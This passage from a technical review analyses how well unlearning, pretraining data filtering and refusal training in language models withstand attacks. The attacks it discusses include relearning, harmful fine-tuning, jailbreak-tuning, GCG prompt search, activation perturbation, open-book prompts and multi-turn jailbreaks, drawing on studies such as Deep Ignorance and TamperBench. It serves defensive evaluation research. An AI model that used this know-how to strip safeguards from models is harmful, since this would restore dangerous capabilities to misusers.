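The strongest directions carry content that forget and retain text share, such as common words and general biology. Much of the weight change from relearning also lies along these directions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the relearning attack placed 34% of its measured weight change in the top 50 directions. The unlearning methods compared with RepSelect placed 33% to 41% of theirs there, and RepSelect placed about 6%.

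Sondej and colleagues also derive how much of an attack can reach the part of the weights that RepSelect changed. If the attack's update has the same directions and relative strengths $\sigma_i$ as the forget-set gradient, and unlearning avoids the top $k$ directions entirely, the share that overlaps is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

If the top directions held 90% of the squared strength, for instance, only 10% of the attack could interfere with the unlearning. This argument applies to fine-tuning on similar text but not to prompts, which don't update the weights, so any protection against prompts needs another explanation.

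The researchers tuned every method to do as well as possible after relearning, then tried other attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured answer probability, the probability that the model gives to a typical token of the correct answer. This is different from WMDP-Bio accuracy, so 16% doesn't mean the model does worse than guessing.

| Attack | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
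| Relearning | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on biology web text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Unrelated fine-tuning on Wikitext | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |

For all three, no attack recovered more than relearning did. RepSelect's protection therefore carried over to quantization and to both other kinds of fine-tuning, which raised its answer probability by at most 0.1 points. The NPO results are much less informative because NPO had lowered the probability by only 2.3 points, which left the attacks little to restore. The gap between the strongest and weakest attacks was about a point.

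NPO removed so little because the researchers stopped every method once its predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted slightly from the original model's. This limit also partly explains why SAM didn't help in their tests, since there was hardly any forgetting to protect. After relearning, NPO with SAM had an answer probability of 15.6%, worse than the 14.8% of NPO alone. The attack, ten passes over 282 texts, was also far heavier than the one in the sharpness-aware study. SAM succeeded on Zephyr-7B in models that had lost about 15 points of general ability, so it may need more aggressive unlearning than a developer can accept.

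### Prompts and attacks adapted to RepSelect

The comparison in which relearning was the most effective attack did not include prompting. Sondej and colleagues tested prompting separately by putting five biology questions with their correct answers before each test question. None of these examples appeared in the test.

On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting with examples almost completely reversed NPO's unlearning. The NPO model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.511, compared with 0.517 for the original model given the same examples. The gradient-difference model rose from 0.320 to 0.394. RepSelect, which had withstood relearning, also withstood this kind of prompt, scoring 0.001 with both five and ten examples.

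The researchers tuned the models again for the prompting test, choosing the settings that gave the best result against five worked examples. RepSelect can therefore produce one model that withstands relearning and another that withstands worked examples, but the experiment doesn't show that a single model withstands both. The two tests also used different scores, so an evaluator can't conclude from NPO's 37-point rise under prompting and 1.1-point rise under relearning that prompting is the stronger attack.

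The results for harmful tendencies suggest that resistance to prompts doesn't guarantee resistance to relearning. The researchers also used unlearning to reduce models' willingness to help with animal cruelty. SimNPO lowered the harmful-answer score on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.027, and adding five harmful examples to the prompt raised it only to 0.031, compared with 0.200 for the original model. Yet in the relearning tests, none of the older methods kept much of its effect on this tendency. Separate tuning weakens this comparison too, but the gap is large.

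Sondej and colleagues also tested two attacks that used knowledge of the defence. The first applied RepSelect's filter to its fine-tuning updates, to concentrate them where the unlearning had occurred. On Llama's biology knowledge, this raised the answer probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, while plain relearning raised it to 3.3%. The attack was also weaker than relearning on Qwen3.5-9B and on the harmful tendency. The second attack removed the 512 strongest directions from its updates. It reached 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for relearning, and taking larger steps didn't help.

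Neither attack worked, which is encouraging, but both left out the directions in which ordinary relearning is most effective. A better-informed attacker could combine those directions with the weaker ones, or search for prompts that exploit the model. Two failed attacks are limited evidence that knowing about RepSelect gives an attacker no advantage.

### Unlearning along minor components

Xiao and colleagues use the same basic idea at a different point in training. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the directions in which activations vary most before computing the unlearning loss. Unlearning then acts mainly on the many directions in which activations vary little. Based on their analysis, they predict that relearning will restore these directions slowly.

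They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which turns the model's MLP outputs at right angles to their original direction. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier filter from two of RepSelect's authors that removes strong directions from the gradient. Every model below went through the same retraining test on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | Before attack | After relearning | Recovery, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
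| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 23.1 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 20.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 19.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 28.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 7.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 |

Adding MCU alone improved RMU's protection by only 2.4 points, but adding it to RMU with CIR improved protection by another 12.4 points. Part of that 12.4-point gain came from a higher score before the attack, but the score after relearning, which doesn't depend on that starting point, still fell from 47.6% to 39.5%. Damage to the model doesn't explain the improvement, because RMU with both additions scored 63.5% on MMLU, compared with 45.5% for plain RMU and 65.1% for the original model.

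A further test supports the proposed reason, since recovery depended on which directions were removed, not just how many. With MLP Breaking and CIR, recovery was 3.6 points after removing the eight strongest directions, 6.7 after removing eight middle-ranking ones, and 8.1 after removing eight random ones.

Xiao and colleagues leave prompting attacks and quantization to future work, so their results add evidence about resistance to relearning but not about whether that resistance carries over to other attacks.

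### When protection carried over

Hardening against one attack protected most reliably against others when all of them change the weights. SAM reduced NPO's recovery from relearning by 8 to 23 points and also helped against fine-tuning on three unrelated datasets. With RepSelect, relearning raised answer probability by only 1.8 points, and milder weight changes raised it by 0.1. In both cases, the other attacks resembled relearning or were weaker versions of it.

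Results for SAM on NPO and, with separately tuned models, for RepSelect support the idea that hardening against relearning also protects against prompting attacks. Random smoothing stopped the same prompts as SAM but protected much less against relearning, so an evaluator can't infer the size of one benefit from the other. Applying LAT to RMU changed recovery by only one point under either kind of attack. A better experiment would run relearning and several prompting attacks on each model in the same hardened set, then check that the models can still write.

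Hardening a model against fine-tuning can make fine-tuning a less reliable upper estimate of what prompts can recover. Prompting recovered 8 points from a model unlearned with ordinary RMU, far fewer than tampering did. Suppose a developer hardened that model until fine-tuning recovered only 5 points, without changing what prompts could recover. The fine-tuning result would then understate the amount recoverable by prompting by 3 points.

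## Models trained on filtered data: resistance to fine-tuning without resistance to supplied text

Few of the unlearned models in the earlier experiments withstood fine-tuning while keeping their general ability, so they give little evidence on whether a model that withstands fine-tuning also withstands other attacks. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) allow a clearer test. The researchers removed text about dual-use biology from the data before training them.

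The models trained on filtered data are a comparison group for unlearned models, because they never saw most of the knowledge that unlearning tries to remove. If missing knowledge were enough to defeat every attack, these models should come closest to resisting them all. They withstood long fine-tuning, but they could answer biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant text. Circuit-breaking, an unlearning method, held up better against supplied text than against long fine-tuning.

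### How the researchers made the models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and exam-style questions. The filtered models differ from the unfiltered one only in their training documents, so the researchers can attribute differences in biology scores to the filtering.

Both filters use a list of 6,178 technical terms, selected from those a language model extracted from papers in the WMDP biology forget set. The strong filter discards every document that contains two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. The weak filter works the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless, so the filter removes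 only 5.0%. In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the documents that contained the unwanted biology, but more than half of all the documents it flagged were harmless.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit-breaking to the unfiltered model. This is the representation rerouting (RR) method from the 65-model study, in which tampering reversed nearly all of its effect. Here the researchers trained LoRA matrices at six layers to redirect the activations on the forget text while preserving those on harmless text. A second version adds latent adversarial training (LAT). Both versions produce unlearned models, because the unfiltered model had already learned the biology.

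The researchers also made the test harder to game, because always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. They dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models had all answered them correctly from the options alone. A separate version, with 1,076 questions, hides the options and compares how probable the model finds each answer. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for one of the released models, lists the scores before any attack:

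| Model | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Unfiltered, circuit-breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Unfiltered, circuit-breaking + LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter, circuit-breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% |
| Strong filter, circuit-breaking + LAT | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% |

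Guessing gives 25% on either version, plus or minus about 3 points. Both filtered models do no better than guessing when the options are hidden. When the options are shown, their lead over guessing is half the unfiltered model's or slightly more, so either some biology got through the filters or the models can eliminate wrong options without knowing the answer. Unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice items, both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

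The strong-filter model and the unfiltered model with circuit-breaking and LAT both score 24.4% when the options are hidden. An evaluator needs an attack to distinguish the first, which never learned most of the biology, from the second, which learned it but no longer shows it.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The main fine-tuning attack trained each model on the forget set, which includes the papers behind the test questions. It ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the researchers averaged the results of two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs. Each step processed up to 32,768 tokens, as much text as the one-step attack in the 65-model study.

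O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores after each attack, and EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, describes the results in its article *Deep Ignorance*. A small amount of fine-tuning returned the circuit-broken model's score to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models' scores also rose, but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

EleutherAI counts a model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack, so the claim that filtering resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning doesn't mean the models stayed at the guessing rate. EleutherAI also doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good text.

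Fine-tuning on unrelated text from Wikitext showed a clearer difference between the defences. The filtered models' biology scores did not rise, while circuit-breaking quickly stopped working. Encyclopedia articles are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models much specialist virology, so most of the knowledge that returned must already have been in their weights.

The choice of text mattered here too. For the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on the 80,000 filtered-out documents that the classifier rated most relevant. With 150 million tokens of each, the WMDP papers raised scores more than these documents did, especially when the answer options were hidden. The researchers expect the gap to narrow if an attacker has all the filtered-out text.

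They also argue that an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text than getting computing power. The full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, whereas producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. But they don't know how the effort of assembling a dataset relates to how well training on it works, so that cost can't be used to measure how secure the model is.

Later work suggests that developers can make fine-tuning attacks even harder. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that suppress medical knowledge during pretraining. At one billion parameters, an attacker had to fine-tune on over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to match the unfiltered model's prediction error on such text.

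Filtering may also work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. The paper leaves open whether this extends to biological models. Even if fine-tuning were very difficult, somebody could still paste a paper into the prompt.

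### Prompts and disturbed activations

Filtering and circuit-breaking ranked in opposite orders against two prompting attacks. The first attack put 16 biology questions with their answers, all from outside the test, before each test question. Filtering gave some protection against this, but circuit-breaking gave more. The second attack used GCG to search for one string of tokens that would help across many questions. Filtering did better on average against this attack.

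In the 65-model study, by contrast, different prompting attacks mostly succeeded on the same models. All of those models had learned the biology before unlearning, so the high correlations may not extend to models that never learned it. The reversal may have occurred because 16 biology questions in the prompt trigger circuit-breaking more strongly than an odd string of tokens does. The GCG search also ran for only 20 steps, and a longer search might have changed the order.

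The activation attack disturbed the network at five points and was tuned on 32 questions from outside the test. Its success depended on whether the questions showed the answer options. When they did, the attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models, and circuit-breaking with LAT withstood it better. When the options were hidden, filtering withstood it better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, an evaluator who used only the usual format, with the options shown, would mistake better test-taking for biological knowledge.

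### Questions with the answer in the prompt

An open-book attack places text containing the answer in the prompt. To test this attack, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Each model answered the questions both from memory (closed-book) and with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book). The open-book test imitates a search tool that always finds the right document.

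The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book test and close to the unfiltered model in the open-book test. Models with circuit-breaking resisted answering even when the abstract came before the question. In the published comparison, those models were also trained on filtered data, but filtering alone did not stop open-book answers, so the protection must have come mainly from circuit-breaking.

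| Attack | Filtering | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | Score rises but stays below the unfiltered model's | Score soon returns to the unfiltered model's level |
| Fine-tuning on Wikitext | No rise | Protection soon fails |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Weaker of the two | Stronger of the two |
| GCG prompts | Stronger of the two on average | Weaker of the two on average |
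| Activation attack, options shown | Weaker than circuit-breaking with LAT | Stronger with LAT |
| Activation attack, options hidden | Stronger of the two | Weaker of the two |
| Open-book questions | Score close to the unfiltered model's | Resists, when added to filtering |

Filtering is the better defence in the fine-tuning row but the worse one in the open-book row. An evaluator who compared these models by fine-tuning alone would choose filtering and miss its main weakness. Because an open-book attack is a type of prompting attack, the success of fine-tuning against a filtered model is not a safe upper estimate of what prompts can achieve if they may contain the answer.

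### Combining filtering with circuit-breaking

Since filtering and circuit-breaking fail against different attacks, the researchers also applied circuit-breaking to the filtered models. The combination withstood worked examples and activation attacks better than filtering alone, and it resisted open-book questions. Its resistance to fine-tuning was about the same as that of filtering alone, or slightly better.

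Plain circuit-breaking reduced the strong-filter model's general performance more than the version with LAT did. Adding the plain version lowered the model's MMLU score from 43.2% to 39.5% and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 55.9% to 48.0%. With LAT included, MMLU fell only to 42.1% and HellaSwag didn't fall.

No model withstood fine-tuning followed by open-book questions. The combined defence failed against this sequence, although it had held up against each attack separately.

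Another addition to filtering, mixing false biology documents into the final stage of training, was less successful. The researchers hoped that wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance. The false documents slowed the fine-tuning attack slightly when the answer options were visible, but they didn't help against the other attacks and sometimes raised the scores. A developer who measured only that form of fine-tuning would have counted them as an improvement.

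### Stored and supplied knowledge

A model can get an answer from its weights or from its prompt, and in either case it still has to use what it has. A simple formula puts these together:

$$\text{score} = g + (1-g)\,a\,[\,k + (1-k)\,s\,]$$

Here $g$ is the guessing rate, $k$ is the share of answers stored in the weights, and $s$ is the share of the remaining answers the prompt supplies. The factor $a$ is the share of the available biology the model uses. Filtering lowers $k$. Circuit-breaking lowers $a$ and leaves $k$ mostly unchanged. Brief fine-tuning restores $a$, long fine-tuning on biology text also raises $k$, and an open-book test raises $s$.

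In an invented example, an unfiltered model stores 24% of the answers, which would give it a score of 43%. Filtering reduces $k$ to zero, circuit-breaking reduces $a$ to zero, and the abstracts supply 80% of the missing answers. Brief fine-tuning restores $a$ to 1 without teaching the model anything.

| Defence | No attack | Brief fine-tuning | Open-book | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 25% | 25% | 85% | 85% |
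| Circuit-breaking | 25% | 43% | 25% | 89% |
| Both defences | 25% | 25% | 25% | 85% |

Neither attack alone raises the score of the model with both defences, but the two together raise it by 60 points. Fine-tuning removes what stops the model from using biology, and the prompt then supplies the biology. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the effect of a joint attack by adding up the results of separate ones, or treat the larger result as an upper limit. The real defences are less complete than those in the example, but the combined defence fails in the same way.

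The formula also suggests a test, which is to fine-tune the model on Wikitext instead of biology text before asking the open-book questions. If fine-tuning matters mainly because it disables circuit-breaking, this should work nearly as well as the original joint attack. If the attack works only with biology text, the fine-tuning must also be teaching the model something it needs to understand the abstracts.

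### Whether open-book success is recovery

When a model reads an answer from supplied text, its score rises, which counts as recovery if recovery is defined by score. But the knowledge came from the attacker, so arguably the model has recovered nothing. O'Brien and colleagues partly concede this, noting that someone with a suitable search tool could use it directly, so the model would probably add little.

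How much the open-book test adds depends on how much its questions require beyond reading. The paper describes them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but Claude's instructions were to write questions that require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The filtered models scored slightly below the unfiltered one on this test. EleutherAI suggests this may be because the best performance draws on both stored and supplied knowledge. If so, the test mostly measures reading, though what a model already knows contributes a little.

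An evaluator who wants to know whether unlearning removed information from the weights should exclude open-book results, where the prompt supplies the information. The same goes for a copyrighted book or somebody's private details, because a model that repeats a passage the user has just pasted in has disclosed nothing new. Long fine-tuning on the forget set raises a similar problem, because it can teach a model new information as well as restore what it knew.

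The objection is much weaker if the goal is to limit what people can do with an assistant that searches the web. Such a model can explain papers, compare them and apply them to a user's problem, and filtering its training data won't prevent this. To measure that danger, an evaluator would need to compare people who have the documents and the model with people who have only the documents, because an open-book score doesn't measure it.

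The joint attack is the relevant test for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it and choose its prompts. For a closed model, the lack of resistance to supplied text can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train on filtered data and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing biology. Open-book success would then be a failure or not depending on who can access the database.

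### Filtering out harmful behaviour

Filtering was less effective against harmful behaviour than against biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The filtered model was also substantially more vulnerable to harmful examples in the prompt.

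The researchers suggest that a filter can remove most sources of a scientific fact because the fact is precise and appears in few documents. But a model doesn't need any particular fact to insult somebody or attempt a harmful request. They caution that results from such small models may not hold for larger ones.

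## Safety-trained models: refusals under prompting and tampering

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually without trying to remove what the model knows. An attack therefore only has to stop the model from refusing, not restore any knowledge. Researchers call this jailbreaking.

This makes the results of fine-tuning easier to interpret than they are for unlearned models. If fine-tuning on a few dozen examples makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests of many kinds, the examples are very unlikely to have taught it the answers. Che and colleagues cite earlier research in which ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

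Refusals may fail differently from unlearning, so results from unlearned models may not apply to safety-trained ones. In the experiments so far, fine-tuning on harmful examples gave a cautious upper estimate of what single prompts could achieve, but not longer conversations. Resistance to harmless fine-tuning was also a poor predictor of resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

### The StrongREJECT score

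A multiple-choice test can't measure refusals well, because the harm lies in what the model writes. The nine-model experiment and *TamperBench* both use StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A second language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) writes the score as

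$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75. An answer that complies and earns a 4 for specificity and a 5 for convincingness scores 0.875, a vague one with a 2 and a 3 scores 0.375, and a refusal scores 0.

The ratings are included because an attack can stop a model from refusing without getting anything useful out of it. The judge must also count an answer as a refusal if it has no relevant content or no specific information that would help the user. A model that produces only gibberish after an attack should therefore score 0.

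Souly and colleagues chose the two ratings by checking, on 15 prompts, which features of an answer best predicted the scores they gave by hand. They took a plain average of the ratings because the best weights changed a lot with the prompts and attacks in the sample, and they wanted the score to remain reasonable for held-out attacks.

The wording of the judge's instructions and the choice of judge both affect the result. The version of the instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tells the judge to give the higher rating when in doubt. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT did consistently well on two collections of answers, but that switching evaluators could change whether a jailbreak was judged to have worked. Evaluators made more mistakes on the collection that left out plain refusals and kept the ambiguous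 answers.

In the first version of *TamperBench*, the gap between two models depended on which judge scored them. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.74 when GPT-4o-mini applied the written rubric and 0.57 when a small model fine-tuned for scoring was used instead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.77 with both judges, so the gap was 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.20 with the fine-tuned model.

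### Nine models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran versions of their eleven attacks on nine public models, all descended from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta's own safety training |
| Two public refusal models | Further fine-tuning to refuse |
| DeRTa | Learned to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun |
| RR | Learned to answer harmful requests with random-seeming text |
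| LAT control | Learned to refuse, without latent adversarial training |
| LAT | Learned to refuse while an adversary disturbed its activations |
| TAR | Learned to refuse despite simulated fine-tuning attacks |
| Lexi-Uncensored | Learned to comply with any request |

All the attacks except unrelated fine-tuning used harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The brief fine-tuning runs used 16 or 64 of these pairs and took 2 to 16 steps. For unrelated fine-tuning, the paper's main text names Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia articles, but its list of settings names UltraChat, a collection of conversations with an assistant. The difference could matter because training a model to answer users may weaken refusals in a way that training it on articles doesn't.

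Che and colleagues jailbroke all the safety-trained models. On eight of the nine, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the StrongREJECT score more than the best of the five single-message prompting attacks. The exception, Lexi-Uncensored, matters little for safety because it already complied with harmful requests, which left fine-tuning few refusals to remove.

The eight successes are encouraging but few. If the nine models were independent, one exception would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true exception rate of up to about 43%. Excluding Lexi-Uncensored, the one exception, would only lower that limit to about 31%. The models share a starting point, so both limits may be too low for a model from another family.

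Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the gains from tampering and the gains from single-turn prompting. They attributed this to the small sample, and calculation supports this explanation. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find a significant correlation only about a quarter of the time. Even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.66 to +0.66, so the experiment can't distinguish a useful correlation from none.

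### Why three components explain so much

When Che and colleagues repeated their principal component analysis on the nine models, three components accounted for 96% of the variation, compared with 89% for the 65 unlearned models. This looks like stronger evidence that the attacks exploit shared weaknesses.

It is probably weaker evidence, because nine models can't vary in many ways. Once the analysis has subtracted each attack's average, the nine rows of results have at most eight independent directions:

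$$\text{rank} \leq \min(9-1,\ 11) = 8$$

Eight components would therefore account for 100% of the variation even if the attacks had nothing in common. The first few get more than an equal share because they are chosen as the directions in which this sample happens to vary most. If the eleven attacks were unrelated and equally variable, three components would account for roughly 70% of the variation across nine models on average, compared with 27% across a very large number of models. If some attacks varied more than others, the average would be above 70%.

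The observed 96% is still well above 70%, so the attacks may have something in common. All eleven attacks also have positive coordinates on the first component, so it represents gaining more, or less, than average under every attack at once. But one unusual model among the nine could produce this pattern. Lexi-Uncensored had less room to gain than the others under any attack, which alone would push every coordinate in the same direction.

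### Cascade and attacks over several turns

Che and colleagues used Cascade as a held-out attack. Cascade is a proprietary method from Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and it spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. The gains from tampering correlated well with Cascade's but generally didn't exceed them, the opposite of the result for single-turn prompts.

An evaluator who had treated the fine-tuning result as an upper estimate would therefore have underestimated what a multi-turn attack could achieve. Cascade probably did better because an attack over several turns can build on what the model has already said. The tampering attacks and the five public prompting attacks each had only one turn, and each had to work for all requests at once. Greater access doesn't explain the difference, since Cascade used only the model's input.

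The fine-tuning also lasted only 16 steps. Since the model already knows the answers, longer training on harmful examples might make it comply with nearly everything, leaving Cascade little to add. A fairer comparison would fine-tune for longer, or let someone hold a conversation with the fine-tuned model. Until researchers try this, evaluators shouldn't treat a result from such short fine-tuning as a ceiling for multi-turn attacks.

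The correlation with Cascade is the more hopeful result, but it too rests on nine models, and one of them could account for much of it. Suppose that two attacks, A and B, raise the scores of eight refusing models by $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ on average, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the two gains are unrelated across those eight. Suppose also that the ninth model already complies and gains nothing from either attack. The correlation across all nine is then

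$$r = \frac{\mu_A\,\mu_B}{\sqrt{(\mu_A^2 + 9\sigma^2)(\mu_B^2 + 9\sigma^2)}}$$

If fine-tuning and a strong conversational attack each add 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, their correlation is 0.80. If fine-tuning adds 0.6 and a weak prompt adds only 0.1, with the same standard deviations, the correlation is 0.28. One compliant model would therefore produce a clear correlation between fine-tuning and the strong attack but not between fine-tuning and the weak one, even though neither attack's results predict how much fine-tuning affects the eight models that refuse.

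These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Che and colleagues found. Cascade was among the most successful attacks in their experiment. Recomputing the correlation without Lexi-Uncensored would show how much of it depends on that model. A strong correlation among the other eight would still need confirming on models that don't all come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* compares 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Some are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The benchmark runs nine tampering attacks and no prompting attacks, so it can help show whether success with one kind of tampering predicts success with another, but not whether it predicts success with prompting.

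| Kind of attack | Versions |
|---|---|
| Unrelated fine-tuning | All weights, or LoRA |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | All weights, LoRA, or examples in French |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Three versions, each pairing harmful examples with a different fixed cue or framing |
| Activation attack | Optimised embeddings |

A fine-tuning attack with a badly chosen learning rate can fail on a model that a better-tuned attack would break. The researchers therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, about 6,700 training runs in all. For each pairing, they kept the run with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question, had not dropped by more than 10% from its pre-attack level.

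Without this limit on lost capability, an attack could count as successful even if it ruined the model. In the first version of the benchmark, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro score of one defended model, ReFAT, from 40% to zero when the researchers chose settings for harmfulness alone. Such a model may comply with every request but would give little useful help. The exact limit also affects the ranking. Relaxing it to 20% raised harmfulness scores especially sharply for three Qwen3 models and one of the defended Llama models. The benchmark used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 44% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and some runs probably passed or failed the limit by chance.

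Every model gave way to at least one attack. The first version reports these scores for four of the larger models:

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A version of jailbreak-tuning usually raised the scores most, even though only 2% of its training examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful examples with LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, while reducing general ability by a similar or smaller amount. Training on harmful examples in another language was about as effective as training on them directly.

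Unrelated fine-tuning did less damage than malicious attacks, and the models ranked differently after it. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34, clearly lower than any of the Llama-3-8B variants, which ranged from 0.41 to 0.62. Qwen3-8B lost this advantage under malicious attacks, where it averaged 0.04 higher than Llama-3-8B-Base, though a gap that small may be chance.

The activation attack raised scores comparatively little on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have underestimated how easily these larger models could be made to comply. This result doesn't establish that activation attacks are weaker in general, because this was the only attack whose settings the researchers didn't tune. Each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run, so they used a single configuration from earlier work.

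### What TamperBench's correlations compare

*TamperBench* reports rank correlations between scoring tests, not between attacks. Each correlation measures how closely changes in two tests' scores track each other across 48 pairings of a model with an attack. Changes in StrongREJECT scores, for example, correlate at 0.71 with changes in scores on JailbreakBench, another test of harmful compliance, and at −0.39 with changes in MMLU-Pro scores.

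The figure of 0.71 means that an attack that raises a model's score on StrongREJECT will probably raise its score on JailbreakBench too. This helps in choosing a test, but even if two tests agreed perfectly, the models most vulnerable to one attack could be the least vulnerable to another. To compare two attacks, a researcher would use a single test and plot each model's score under one attack against its score under the other. With 21 models, a correlation above about 0.43 would be significant, though the threshold would be somewhat higher if models from the same family behave alike.

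Even those correlations would need careful interpretation, because the models differ so much in ability. In the current version, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base refuse almost equally often after malicious attacks, in 12% and 10% of cases, but the small model averages 0.76 and the large one 0.84. If the small model refused as rarely as the large one, its average would rise only to about 0.78. Most of the gap comes from the small model's vaguer and less convincing answers rather than from greater resistance to jailbreaking.

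Differences in capability have the same effect here as headroom does in the unlearned models. A more capable model gives more specific answers under any attack that gets past its refusals, so the scores from any two such attacks will correlate across models of different sizes. An evaluator could reduce the problem by correlating refusal rates instead of StrongREJECT scores, or by comparing only models of similar ability.

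### CRL: a prediction that failed

The model defended with CRL (contrastive representation learning) provides a clearer test of whether the effects of unrelated fine-tuning predict those of malicious tampering. CRL, called Triplet in the first version of *TamperBench*, trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests lie close together, which is meant to keep the model from answering them in detail. The method was designed to withstand prompting and embedding attacks.

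To check its implementation of CRL, *TamperBench* tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it cut the success rate of GCG prompts from 15% to 5%. The benchmark's tampering results are for a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Average StrongREJECT score | Undefended | CRL |
|---|---|---|
| After unrelated fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| After malicious attacks | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both models had the same score after the malicious attacks, though an evaluator who had run only unrelated fine-tuning would have expected CRL to help. CRL would have scored 0.76 if its benefit had stayed the same in absolute terms, or 0.63 if it had stayed the same in proportion. The GCG result would have been just as misleading.

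The first version of the benchmark made CRL look much more effective. Malicious attacks averaged 0.52 on the model with CRL and 0.77 on the undefended one, and the researchers named CRL the leading defence. Its attacks were lighter, however. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning used 64 examples, and jailbreak-tuning used 5,000, of which about 100 were harmful. In the current version, each of these attacks trains on 1,350 harmful examples for up to 1,024 steps. The average rose by 0.08 for the undefended model and by 0.33 for CRL. Other details also changed, but the simplest explanation is that CRL slowed the attacks without stopping them.

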